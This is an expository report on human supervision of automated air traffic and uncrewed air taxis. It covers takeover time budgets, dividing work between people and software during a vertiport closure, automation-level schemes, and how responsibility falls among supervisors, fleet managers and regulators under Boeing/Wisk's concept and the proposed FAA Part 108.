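A time budget compares how long a takeover lasts with how long the traffic allows. Suppose two air taxis fly head-on at the same altitude, each at 120 knots. They close at 240 knots, or four nautical miles a minute. An alert sounds when they are six miles apart, and the required minimum is half a mile. The time available is

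(alert distance − minimum separation) ÷ closing speed = (6 − 0.5) ÷ 4 = 1.375 minutes,

or about 82 seconds.

The aircraft needs the last part of this time to turn. At 120 knots, turning three degrees a second, an air taxi flies a circle with a radius of about 0.64 miles. If the other aircraft keeps flying straight, the turn has to begin when the two are about 1.65 miles apart, 17 seconds before they would otherwise reach the half-mile minimum.

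Willems and Truitt's experiment measured times for two of the supervisor's steps. While watching traffic, controllers took about 2.5 seconds to respond to a tone that signaled them to rate their workload. They took 6.2 seconds to answer each question about busy traffic. The time budget below assumes that a supervisor needs answers to five such questions, for example about the two aircraft's altitudes, their intended paths and whether there is free space to one side.

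| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 2.5 | Measured |
| Rebuilding the picture | 31 | Time per fact measured, number of facts assumed |
| Deciding what to do | 15 | Illustrative |
| Sending the command | 5 | Illustrative |
| The aircraft's turn | 17 | Calculated |
| **Total** | **70.5** | |
| **Left over** | **12** | |

Twelve seconds is a thin margin, and the times were measured under favourable conditions. The controllers expected the tone, which came every five minutes, and the researcher on the telephone told them which aircraft to look at. Answer times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds. A supervisor who took 11 seconds to find each fact would need about 95 seconds in all and would run out of time. A safety case has to cover slow takeovers as well as average ones.

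Deciding could also take longer than 15 seconds, because the supervisor first has to judge whether to step in at all. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of management by exception. Acting at once may undo a solution that the software was about to carry out, but waiting 12 seconds to see what the software does uses up the whole margin in this example.

The budget also depends on the alert working. If the software misses the conflict, the supervisor has to spot it unaided. The students in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment took about 28 seconds to spot two aircraft at the same altitude in their second hour of watching. Replacing the 2.5 seconds in the budget with 28 makes the takeover last 96 seconds, which is too long. A supervisor might also miss the conflict entirely, as the students sometimes did.

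Designers can gain time by alerting the supervisor earlier or by leaving the supervisor less to find out. A controller who is being relieved briefs the replacement on the traffic. Software could give a similar briefing at a takeover by displaying the two aircraft, their intended paths and its own last instruction to each. If the display answered three of the five questions, it would save nearly 19 seconds, minus the time needed to read it. Endsley and colleagues recommended similar displays to help controllers predict where aircraft are going.

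### When the aircraft must protect itself

Human takeover can count as protection against collisions in a safety case only if slow supervisors also finish in time. In the example, an average takeover needs an alert at about 5.2 miles and a slow one at about 6.8. If the sensors or the crowded airspace allow an alert only at three miles, the supervisor has 37.5 seconds. Sending the command and turning the aircraft take 22 seconds, which leaves about 15 to notice the alert, understand the traffic and decide, and better training would not lengthen that time much.

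Takeover also fails as a barrier when one fault causes several conflicts. If two pairs of air taxis set off alerts at the same time, a supervisor who handles them one after the other sends the second command about 105 seconds after the alert, and by then the second pair has lost separation. If the data link has failed, the supervisor cannot send a command at all.

In these cases the aircraft must be able to respond safely without waiting for anyone. Airliners already carry part of such a system. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes how the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) shows pilots nearby traffic and warns them when a collision may be imminent. Pilots normally fly the escape manoeuvre themselves, but an uncrewed air taxi would have to fly it automatically, using sensors that do not depend on the failed traffic software.

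An automatic response can back up a supervisor who doesn't act in time. Suppose each air taxi turns away on its own if the other comes within two miles. The aircraft take 60 seconds to close from six miles to two, and an average supervisor in the example needs 53.5 seconds to send a command. An average supervisor therefore just has time to find a gentler solution before the automatic turn begins, and if the supervisor is slower, the turn prevents a collision. The turn must still leave the aircraft somewhere safe, with enough battery to reach a free landing pad.

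The designer must also decide which command prevails if the supervisor and the automation issue conflicting ones. In 2002 an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. Less than a minute before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the airliner to descend. The onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) then issued a command to climb to the airliner's crew and a command to descend to the cargo jet's crew. The airliner's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller's late intervention overrode an automatic response that would probably have prevented the collision.

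After an automatic manoeuvre, the supervisor still has to sort out the surrounding traffic, but now has minutes to do so. How many minutes depends on how dense the traffic is. The National Research Council panel recommended modelling recovery in dense traffic for each proposed design, and using simulators to study how people respond to rare, unexpected events.

### Loss of manual skill

A controller's mental picture of the traffic can fade within half an hour, but skill should fade much more slowly. The controllers in these experiments were in practice. Those in Willems and Truitt's study had worked traffic for an average of nearly 12 of the previous 12 months, and those from Jacksonville had spent at least 16 hours at a control position in the previous month. Loss of skill therefore cannot explain their results, and the measured times in the budget come from people at or near their best.

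Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they do not use is plausible, and there is some direct evidence from airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

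A traffic supervisor's takeover consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking. The supervisor has to picture where several aircraft will be in a minute and choose a safe change, but doesn't steer them. If supervisors are like pilots, they would lose the skills they most need while keeping less important ones. This is an inference from another job, though, and the pilot study doesn't show how fast a controller's judgement would decline or how much practice would preserve it.

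Months of uneventful watching could lengthen two parts of the time budget, the 31 seconds for rebuilding the picture and the 15 seconds for deciding. Supervisors who have just finished training will probably have the fastest takeover times in any trial. To measure how much skill they lose, an employer would have to retest the same people after several months of mostly watching.

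## Dividing the work between people and automation

When a supervisor takes over from the software, how much they have to work out depends on which decisions it was making. Engineers assign those decisions through function allocation, the choice of which tasks people do, which automation does and which they share.

Suppose a fire alarm closes a vertiport while six uncrewed air taxis are flying to it. Each taxi circles automatically until it gets a new destination. Two other vertiports are within reach. North has two free pads and East has four. The table gives invented figures for how long each taxi can fly before it starts using its emergency reserve, and how far away each vertiport is.

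| Taxi | Energy above reserve (minutes) | Flight to North (minutes) | Flight to East (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 7 |

Taxis 1 and 2 can reach only North, so they need both of its pads. If every taxi flew to the nearest vertiport, taxis 1 and 3 would fill North after five minutes, and taxi 2 would arrive a minute later with nowhere to land. Taxi 1 also has to leave within two minutes.

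### From a list of functions to a job

Dividing the work starts with listing the tasks the airspace needs done, regardless of who or what does them. In the NASA paper *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues define a function as an abstract task, such as keeping aircraft apart, and an agent as any person or machine that can carry it out. Pilots now keep aircraft apart partly by looking out of the window, but an aircraft with nobody on board needs another way to perform the same function.

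The designer then splits each function into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, planning a solution and acting. For the closure, gathering information means detecting that the vertiport has shut and checking the taxis' energy levels and which pads are free. Analysing it means working out which taxi can reach which site. Planning means choosing alternative sites and the order of arrivals, and acting means sending the new routes and informing passengers, vertiport staff and controllers.

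Next, each step must be assigned to a person or a machine. A traditional method, dating to a 1951 report on air traffic control by psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, is to list what people do better and what machines do better. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues object that such lists treat human ability as fixed regardless of the design and ignore how people and machines work together. They also point out that the Fitts report called people poor *passive* monitors, which doesn't rule out designs that make monitoring more active.

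Finally, the designer lists all the tasks left to each person and asks whether together they make a job someone could do. Vu, Strybel and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Air Mobility (UAM)*, provided material for this check by analysing an early air taxi service, with pilots on board, that uses a vertiport between an airport's parallel runways. They broke the work of four human positions into goals, sub-goals and plans that state when each task applies. For example, the fleet manager watches whether each taxi will reach the corridor on time. If one will not, the manager changes its speed or route, or moves it in the arrival order and assigns a new time.

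Monitoring was the most common task in all four positions. The tower controller would step in only when safety required it, and Vu and colleagues note that this becomes a vigilance task if such moments are rare. Assignments that each look sensible can still add up to a job that is mostly watching. The analysis assumed light traffic and clear weather and left out people's other duties, so it cannot show whether they would have time for everything.

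Some of the monitoring may be missing from the designer's list. Neogi and colleagues explain that when one agent has the authority to do a task and another is responsible for the outcome, the responsible agent has to check the work. If software chooses where taxi 2 lands but the supervisor answers for the choice, the supervisor still has to look at the energy figures.

That checking can fail even when fatigue and boredom play no part. Neogi and colleagues describe a computer simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University, in which simulated agents monitored five electric aircraft making 60 delivery flights in a day. One aircraft had a degraded battery and would eventually have taken off without enough energy to finish its flight. None of the forms of monitoring the group tried detected the problem perfectly. Accuracy depended on what information each agent had and when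 it checked.

### Who acts as time runs short

The right person or automated system for a task can change within a few minutes. Sakakeeny and colleagues designed their framework for m:N operations, in which m people oversee a larger number of aircraft, N. They applied it to keeping aircraft apart.

With one remote pilot per aircraft, the air traffic controller leads while a conflict is distant. As it gets closer, the remote pilot takes the lead, because the controller no longer has time to assess the conflict and pass on an instruction. In the last moments, the aircraft has to act by itself. A remote pilot with several aircraft may answer the controller too slowly even when the conflict is distant, so the remote pilot leads from the start, followed by the software on the ground and then the aircraft.

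If the control link fails, the aircraft leads at every stage, although people can still warn other traffic and move it out of the way.

Suppose taxi 2 lost its link just before the vertiport closed. It might not learn of the closure, so it needs a way to recognise a closed pad, a list of alternatives stored on board and a rule for picking one within its energy limit, which excludes East. The supervisor can help by keeping a pad at North free, but only if the taxi behaves predictably. Sakakeeny and colleagues list how to ensure this predictability as an open research question.

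Their framework is a reasoned proposal that they did not test. It gives no times at which the lead should pass from one agent to the next, though a designer could set them with a takeover time budget. Leading means having authority, but the framework also leaves open whether the remote pilot remains responsible for what the software does.

### What an automation level settles

Designers often summarise how work is divided between people and automation as a level of automation. The best-known scale comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who argued in 2000 that the level can be set separately for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For example, software could read every aircraft's battery level and calculate its range while a person makes all the decisions.

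Their scale for decisions runs from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer acts and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. If taxi 1's supervisor is busy and does not respond for two minutes, a level 5 system leaves the taxi circling until it can no longer reach North without using its reserve, whereas a level 6 system sends it to North.

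SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, describes levels of automation by the human's role. In SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, an "enhanced decision-maker" (level 1) chooses from options the automation presents. A "director" (level 2) reviews and improves the automation's best solution and has the final say. A "supervisor" (level 3) decides what to hand to the automation, oversees it and can override it.

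The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its levels for artificial intelligence on the four-part model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. EASA now distinguishes four levels, from 0 to 3 (*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2026). The sub-levels below come from Issue 02 of its concept paper (2024).

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the human user |
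|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Not applicable |
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the user directs it and can check every decision | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself while the user supervises and can step in on any action | Partial |
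| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

SESAR JU's *Why this update and what are the key changes?* describes the programme's automation strategy as aligned with EASA's roadmap, but their level numbers do not match. At SESAR's level 2, the human is a director who has the final say over a proposed solution. This role corresponds to EASA's level 1B, or to 2A if the software also carries out the solution. "Level 2" is therefore ambiguous in a contract or safety case that does not name the scheme.

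In EASA's example of level 3A, an operator oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert, which is very close to a fleet supervisor's job. Guidance for that level is still a proposal. *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (EASA, 2026) announces Issue 03, the first version to cover level 3, which was open for comment until 12 August.

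A level defines who may decide, who may act and how far a person may override the result. In EASA's scheme, it also helps determine how much evidence the developer must supply. EASA assigns each system one fixed level, the highest it can reach, although the division of work may change during a flight. Issue 02 also classifies only systems that use machine learning. If conventional software diverted the six taxis, it would have no level, although the supervisor's job would be the same.

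No level guarantees that the person has the time, awareness and skill to use their authority. EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks for a workable role with training, alerts and a means of recovery.

### Steering traffic without steering aircraft

A supervisor who cannot direct every aircraft can still change the rules and plans that the aircraft follow. *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic* (Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius, 2021) uses a method called the Joint Control Framework to examine when a person can do this. The analyst marks on a timeline each time the person perceives, decides or does something, and places it at one of six levels of abstraction. Here the levels are applied to the closed vertiport.

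| Level | Question | In the vertiport closure |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | A single closed site, or smoke drifting towards North as well |
| 5. Effects | What should we achieve? | Safe landings and short delays |
| 4. Values | How much is enough, and what gives way? | The minimum energy on landing |
| 3. Generic plans | Which standard plan fits? | Give the nearest pads to the taxis with least energy |
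| 2. Implementation | How does the plan apply here? | Taxis 1 and 2 go to North |
| 1. Physical | What does each aircraft do? | Taxi 1 turns left |

In their main scenario, a controller named Sam manages drones over a Swedish city. Two delivery companies fly from neighbouring hubs, and in the evening rush their drones cross paths so often that they keep having to avoid one another. Sam cannot steer the drones herself, but she can put a geofence (a virtual boundary) around each hub to keep out the other company's drones, and she can assign the companies different altitudes.

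Lundberg and colleagues deliberately withheld level 1. A controller today handles about 7 to 15 aircraft in a sector, and someone steering drones one at a time would have no attention left for planning. Sam works mainly at levels 2 and 3.

In the original story, Sam reacts to conflicts that are already happening. For the simulator version, the researchers moved her task to just before the two services start flying, when she can still try things out. In their timeline of 3 minutes and 23 seconds, the operator sees at 0:16 that the routes cross, and speeds up the simulation at 1:06 to see where conflicts develop. Geofences go up at 1:47. Some conflicts remain between the hubs, so the operator changes one company's altitude at 2:40 and runs the simulation forward again to check.

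The researchers played the scenario several times themselves, so the timeline is a better guide to the order of the work than to a typical controller's speed. Even this practised run took longer than the two minutes that taxi 1 can wait. Plans for a closure should therefore be tried out beforehand, for instance to set a rule that the taxis with the least energy get the nearest pads.

A designer's early choices also limit what a supervisor can do later. When air traffic controllers discussed the scenario, they asked what would happen if an ambulance helicopter landed somewhere other than the hospital. The software let drones fly freely outside closed areas, so it supported a moving geofence but not a reserved tube of airspace. Similarly, a supervisor who sees smoke drifting towards North needs a command that removes North from the software's options, because overriding individual routes would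 be slower.

### The closure under three allocations

In each allocation below, software detects the closure and alerts the supervisor. The differences come afterwards.

| | Software informs | Software proposes | Software acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking energy | Software shows readings, supervisor compares them | Software | Software |
| Choosing alternatives | Supervisor | Software, with the supervisor's approval | Software |
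| Ordering arrivals | Supervisor | Software, with the supervisor's approval | Software |
| Informing people | Supervisor, by phone and radio | Software, after approval | Software, at once |
| What the supervisor knows | Why each taxi is going where | The plan, and any reasons on the display | That six taxis have new destinations |
| What the supervisor can change | Everything, while energy allows | Any part of the plan before approval | The route of any taxi that can still reach another site |
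| EASA level, if it uses machine learning | 1A | 2A | 2B or 3A, depending on the power to step in |

When the software only informs, speed is the main problem. The supervisor has to look up 20 facts: six energy readings, twelve flight times and two counts of free pads. Willems and Truitt measured 6.2 seconds per fact in controllers watching busy traffic. At that rate the lookups take 124 seconds, but taxi 1 has only 120. If the supervisor reads the six energy levels first and then deals with the taxi that has the lowest, only ten facts are needed before deciding about taxi 1. With 15 seconds to decide and 5 to send the command, taxi 1 gets its route after 82 seconds. A list sorted by energy would save more time.

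Ordering the arrivals by hand is also harder. If taxis 3 to 6 all turned towards East at once, they would land a minute apart. If the supervisor sends them one at a time in numerical order, 32 seconds apart, they would land only 28 seconds apart. She then has to delay some of them, and taxi 3 has the least energy to spare.

But she also phones East to say that four taxis are coming, and the staff tell her that a broken-down aircraft is blocking one of the four pads, which the software still lists as free. Only taxi 6 has enough energy to reach an airport farther away, and only if it turns within five minutes of the closure. She is still assigning destinations, so she can send it there.

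When the software proposes a plan, it gets the energy limits and spacing right within seconds but includes the blocked pad. Checking all 20 facts would take as long as gathering them, so the supervisor will probably check a few and trust the rest. She should be able to approve each taxi's part of the plan separately, because if she can only accept or reject the whole plan, a doubt about East will delay taxi 1, which is not going there.

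When the software acts at once, taxis 1 and 2 are safest, and the arrivals are evenly spaced. The supervisor has nearly five minutes to redirect taxi 6, but she may never hear that she needs to. East's staff know about the blocked pad and would have told her by phone, but the automatic notice has replaced that call. If she doesn't hear, taxi 3 would reach East last, after ten minutes, with four minutes of energy above its reserve and no pad. Informing people was also how the supervisor gathered information, though it had looked like the easiest task to automate. One remedy is for the software to request confirmation of each pad from East and alert the supervisor to any refusal.

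The designer could also combine allocations according to the time available, as the NASA framework suggests. The software would send taxis 1 and 2 to North immediately and propose destinations for the other four. None of those four has to leave for East within the first four minutes, so the supervisor would have time to call East before approving the proposals.

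## Defining who is responsible for what in urban air mobility

In the vertiport example, one supervisor handled the whole closure. A real air taxi service would divide this work among several people, who might work for different companies. The operator would plan and monitor the flights, another company would run the vertiport, and a third might supply the data link to the aircraft. Companies and regulators have proposed titles and duties for these people, but have written much less about who is responsible when something goes wrong with a flight.

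### The Boeing and Wisk concept

*Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), by Boeing and its subsidiary Wisk, sets out detailed roles for pilotless air taxis. It describes flights from about 2028, when aircraft would carry four to six passengers along fixed routes and air traffic controllers would still be responsible for separation.

A fleet manager at the operator's operations centre turns expected demand into a schedule and prepares a "mission intent" for each flight, a file containing the route, timing, expected energy use and alternative landing sites. A multi-vehicle supervisor reviews the file and accepts or rejects it. A supervisor who accepts it takes legal responsibility for the flight and sends the file to the aircraft. During the flight, the supervisor monitors the aircraft and up to two others, talks to air traffic control and can change the route, heading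 or altitude. The supervisor's responsibility ends when they disconnect the control link after the landing and final report.

Boeing does not regard the supervisor as a remote pilot, because the aircraft stabilises itself and follows its route automatically. Legally, though, the supervisor would be very close to a pilot in command, who under US rules is directly responsible for a flight and has final authority over it. The concept also gives the supervisor final authority over changes to the flight, but does not specify a licence for the job.

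The supervisor also relies on other people's checks. A pilot in command has to judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly. The supervisor is not at the vertiport, so trained and certified ground staff would make that judgement. In Boeing's sequence, they finish their checks after the supervisor has accepted responsibility. The supervisor still has to authorise the take-off, so a careful operator could treat the acceptance as provisional until the ground staff report.

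The fleet manager's legal position is less clear. Boeing gives the fleet manager the formal role of flight dispatcher. At US airlines, dispatchers share responsibility with the pilot in command, as the FAA (2026) describes in a proposed rule. But charter operators fly under a different part of the regulations and generally do not need licensed dispatchers. Boeing expects air taxi companies to operate under either part, so a fleet manager who plans a flight badly might share the blame at one company but not at another.

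A vertiport manager allocates pads and gates and directs movement on the surface, while air traffic control keeps authority over the airspace. Boeing thinks that companies like today's heliport operators may manage vertiports, and that third parties would probably train and certify their staff without FAA oversight. Electric air taxis have little energy for hovering or rerouting, so a flight would depend heavily on a pad reservation from someone the FAA does not supervise.

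The traffic service provider runs the control link and supplies traffic, weather and route data. Its separation software would at first run in "shadow mode", advising operators while controllers remained responsible for separation. The software would take over separation after about 2032. The concept describes these services at length but doesn't specify job titles or duties for the provider's staff.

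### Part 108 and the HAIKU project

The FAA has proposed different roles for drones that fly beyond their operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS). Under the proposed rule, known as Part 108, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. Flight coordinators would oversee flights directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, though both would have to pass a security check that may include fingerprinting.

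The FAA presents the two positions as requirements for operators whose higher-risk flights require a certificate. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* describes them more broadly, with a supervisor for every operation and coordinators where needed. An operator with a few small drones would want to know which reading is right.

Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so these roles would not cover passenger air taxis. They could still serve as a model for air taxis. *How Part 108 Could Pave the Runway to LA 2028*, a guest article in AVweb, argues that the rule could change what "pilot in command" means for pilotless passenger flights.

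The rule is not yet final, and either role could still change. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 but missed its 7 December 2026 deadline for issuing the final version. On 8 December, the text was still under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The EU-funded HAIKU project has worked on AI assistants for six aviation jobs, including a "UAM coordinator" who manages urban air traffic. *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, a project summary in the EU's research database, CORDIS, reports that the team had run a first round of validation for all six by February 2024. CORDIS also lists a second validation report and a task analysis of future roles, but describes only their purpose, not their findings. These summaries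 do not specify what orders the coordinator may give or who is liable if the assistant's advice is wrong.

The title "coordinator" is also easy to misread. HAIKU's coordinator manages traffic, much like Sam in the Swedish drone scenario, whereas a Part 108 flight coordinator oversees one operator's drones. A contract between a drone company and a traffic service should therefore define the job by what the coordinator is authorized to do.

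In the table, a dash means that the published description leaves the point open.

| Role | Duties | Authority | Information | Qualification | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | Schedules and plans flights, handles disruptions | Replans the fleet, but the supervisor approves changes to a flight | Demand, weather, airspace and vertiport capacity | Acts as dispatcher, no licence named | — |
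| Multi-vehicle supervisor | Accepts plans, monitors flights, talks to controllers | Can override an aircraft while the link works | Position, aircraft health, winds, energy | — | Accepts it for each flight |
| Vertiport manager | Allocates pads and gates | Surface only | Pad sensors, reservations, local weather | Probably third-party certification | — |
| Service provider's staff | Run the link, supply data | No power over separation at first | Link status, traffic, weather | — | — |
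| UAM coordinator (HAIKU) | Manages urban air traffic with an AI assistant | — | — | — | — |
| Operations supervisor (Part 108) | Ensures compliance and training | Over the whole operation | — | Training and security check, no pilot certificate | Overall safety and security |
| Flight coordinator (Part 108) | Oversees flights | Can intervene for safety | — | Training and security check, no pilot certificate | Mostly with the company |

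### Controlling, managing and assisting

A person's attention depends less on their job title than on how they can control the aircraft. *Attentional Considerations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations* (Sato, Politowicz and colleagues) therefore distinguishes three kinds of human responsibility by type of control. A pilot in command controls one aircraft directly. A system operator manages several by giving them goals or flight paths, but cannot fly any of them by hand. A system assistant gives the automation a broad goal, such as completing twenty deliveries, and helps only when something fails.

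For the pilot in command, the main risk is having too much to do at once. Sato and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Harris and others in which people handled several tasks better when they could switch the automation on and off themselves than when the experimenters fixed its use. A pilot with that choice could hand over some of the work when busy.

There is only weak evidence that a system operator may understand what each aircraft is doing but predict its path poorly. Sato and colleagues base this claim on a 1999 experiment by Endsley and Kaber, in which people and software shared the task of eliminating targets. People predicted less well at low levels of automation, when they made all the decisions, which is unlike a system operator's work. A more relevant finding from the experiment is that performance recovered more slowly after the automation failed if the software had been doing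 much of the work.

The system assistant is most exposed to complacency and the vigilance decrement because the job is mainly watching. Boeing's supervisor is a system operator by design because they accept plans and can change them. But Boeing wants flights to be so predictable that changes are rare, so on a quiet day the supervisor would effectively become a system assistant.

Sato and colleagues assign responsibility for safe flight to the automation when the person is only an assistant, which makes sense if responsibility means carrying out the task. Legal responsibility, however, has to fall on a person or a company, because nobody can fine software or take away its licence. The Boeing concept puts this responsibility on the supervisor, who on most flights would have little to do except watch.

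### A test for a role

A designer can check a role one event at a time. For each event, the designer names the person who will answer for the outcome and asks whether that person has:

- the authority to change the outcome
- the information to choose well
- the time to act.

The takeover time budget is used to test whether a supervisor has enough time to act. The supervisor also needs information and a way to command the aircraft, and the role fails if any of the three is missing. For example, a supervisor with perfect information and ten minutes to spare still cannot divert an aircraft that cannot receive commands.

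The same exercise reveals decisions assigned to nobody or to two people. Two people can safely share a decision if a clear rule settles whose instruction prevails. The lack of such a rule contributed to the Überlingen collision.

### An air taxi loses its control link

Suppose an air taxi is cruising over a city at 120 knots when its control link fails 12 nautical miles, or about six minutes, from its destination. Under the Boeing concept, the aircraft tries to restore the link and continues along its planned route under its last clearance. If the link stays down, its transponder sends 7400, the code for an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link. The supervisor checks that the code is showing and tells the controller by a backup channel, such as a telephone. Radio may be unavailable, because at some sites the supervisor's calls would travel over the failed link to a transmitter on the aircraft.

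Two minutes later, a tug breaks down on the pad reserved for the taxi while towing another aircraft. Normally the vertiport manager would tell the supervisor, who would send the taxi elsewhere. But the taxi is now four minutes away and the supervisor cannot contact it.

| Decision | Who answers for it | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue or divert | Supervisor, who accepted the flight | None | Position, but probably no live battery data | Irrelevant without a link |
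| Tell the controller | Supervisor | Yes | Yes | Enough for one aircraft |
| Keep other traffic clear | Controller | Over other aircraft only | Enough if the taxi flies as cleared | Depends on traffic |
| Find a free pad | Unclear | Vertiport manager controls the pads | Only if someone calls | Four minutes |
| Land or break off | Supervisor normally, unclear without a link | None for the supervisor | Depends on sensors at the pad | Last moments of the approach |
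| Restore the link | Service provider, but no named person | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The supervisor fails the test on the decision to continue or divert. Boeing states that the supervisor cannot override the aircraft when the link is accidentally lost in flight, but not whether the supervisor remains legally responsible. The concept should address this, since it already ends the supervisor's responsibility when the link is disconnected on purpose after landing.

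Losing the link also leaves a gap at landing. In normal flight, the supervisor makes a final check and commands the landing, or decides whether to hold or divert if the landing instructions do not arrive. Without the link, the onboard automation would presumably have to make these decisions. Boeing expects it to complete the flight safely, but allows the system that detects hazards on the pad to be on the aircraft, on the ground or split between the two. If only the vertiport's cameras can detect the broken tug, and their warning travels over the failed link, the taxi would descend towards an occupied pad. To avoid this, the aircraft needs its own sensors or a separate link for the warning.

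Boeing also permits the systems that detect other traffic to be entirely on the ground. If they are, one radio failure could take away both the supervisor's control and the aircraft's protection from collisions.

The concept calls for coordination with vertiport managers about landing sites but does not assign the task to anyone. If an aircraft needs another pad, the task could fall to the supervisor, who is responsible for the flight, or to the fleet manager, who coordinates the response to disruptions. Both might contact the vertiport with different requests, or each might assume that the other had done so. One solution would be for the fleet manager to handle all contact with vertiports, starting with the alternatives in the mission intent, while the supervisor deals only with air traffic control.

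Meanwhile, the supervisor may have two other aircraft to watch. Boeing suggests passing them to a colleague, under procedures that operators and regulators would agree on later. Those procedures would have to specify when responsibility passes, as controllers' handovers do, and give the colleague time to understand the state of both flights.

Boeing treats a lost link as a loss of efficiency rather than a threat to life, which is reasonable for one aircraft with working automation and a free pad. But a failure of the provider's network could cut off many aircraft at once. If ten supervisors called the same controller in turn for 45 seconds each, the last call would end after seven and a half minutes, too late for an air taxi six minutes from landing. The transponder codes would alert the controller sooner, but they carry no information about blocked pads.

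The supervisor does better on decisions made before take-off, when they have the authority to reject a flight and a mission intent that lists the alternative landing sites. Even then, time could be short. With three aircraft on 30-minute flights and brief stops between flights, the supervisor would receive a new plan about every ten minutes and have to review it while watching the other aircraft. If the operator allows enough time for this review, it can fairly hold the supervisor responsible for accepting a plan with no usable alternative landing sites. The companies that designed and approved the aircraft's automation should be responsible for what the aircraft does after the link fails.

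Part 108 comes closer to this arrangement for drones. According to the FAA, the operator would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for losing contact with a drone. The operator has months to test these procedures. A flight coordinator still could not intervene without a link, but would at least have the operator's procedure.

### When the supervisor has to step in

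A supervisor with a working link may still not know when to use it. In *Wisk Aero's latest ConOps*, the journalist Philip Butterworth-Hayes objects that the human's role as the ultimate backup remains unclear. The concept does not specify which incidents require the supervisor to change the flight path, or how much control then passes to the ground. He also asks what further information or controls the supervisor would need if the aircraft can already handle a full range of hazards.

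The concept partly defines the supervisor's responsibilities. The supervisor can choose another stored route or send a heading and altitude, but cannot take over the stability controls. Wisk's *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* gives the example of redirecting an aircraft when its landing site becomes unavailable. This task suits a human supervisor, who can phone the vertiport.

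It is harder to say when a supervisor should intervene. Boeing makes supervisors responsible for checking, before and during flight, that each path avoids traffic, weather and obstacles. Yet the aircraft is supposed to avoid these hazards by itself, and intervention is "possible" but not "required". If an air taxi flew into a thunderstorm, an investigator could argue that the supervisor should have diverted it, and the supervisor could reply that avoiding storms was the automation's job. The operator could prevent this dispute by writing down limits, such as a wind speed or energy reserve at which the supervisor must act.

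Butterworth-Hayes also suspects that both the supervisor and the service provider could change the flight path. He is right in at least one case, because a provider's ground-based system could send an avoidance manoeuvre straight to the aircraft, which would carry it out without the supervisor's approval. The aircraft could then return to its route automatically or at the supervisor's command. Unless the designer specifies which, the supervisor might send a new heading just as the aircraft turns back by itself.

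The Chinese manufacturer EHang has a simpler plan. As Butterworth-Hayes describes it, staff at the operations centre could use a wireless network to take control of the aircraft and land it at the nearest site. This human backup is easier to understand, but it depends entirely on the wireless network, so it would not help in the lost-link example.

### Responsibility of the person and the company

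The FAA wrote that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" when explaining why drone staff would not need pilot certificates (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). It reasoned that the industry increasingly relies on technology, rather than human intervention, to keep flights safe. Commercial UAV News calls this a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability, in which the company has the main responsibility for ensuring that its staff are qualified. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the drone industry association AUVSI supports giving the responsibility to the company that holds the authorisation.

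The best argument for holding the company responsible is that it controls most of what determines the outcome. It chooses the software, trains the staff and decides how many aircraft each person watches. Under Part 108, it could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than they could manage in an emergency, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). If several drones developed faults at once and overwhelmed the coordinator, investigators would have reason to look first at whoever set the workload. A rule that blamed the coordinator would punish someone with little control over the causes and give the company less reason to fix them.

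Opponents want to keep a qualified person in charge. The drone company DroneUp argues that removing the remote pilot weakens certification standards essential to aviation safety, and it finds the term "flight coordinator" ambiguous. DLA Piper (2025) reported in October that industry groups had also objected to the limits on coordinators, who would send high-level commands through automated systems and could not control the drone directly.

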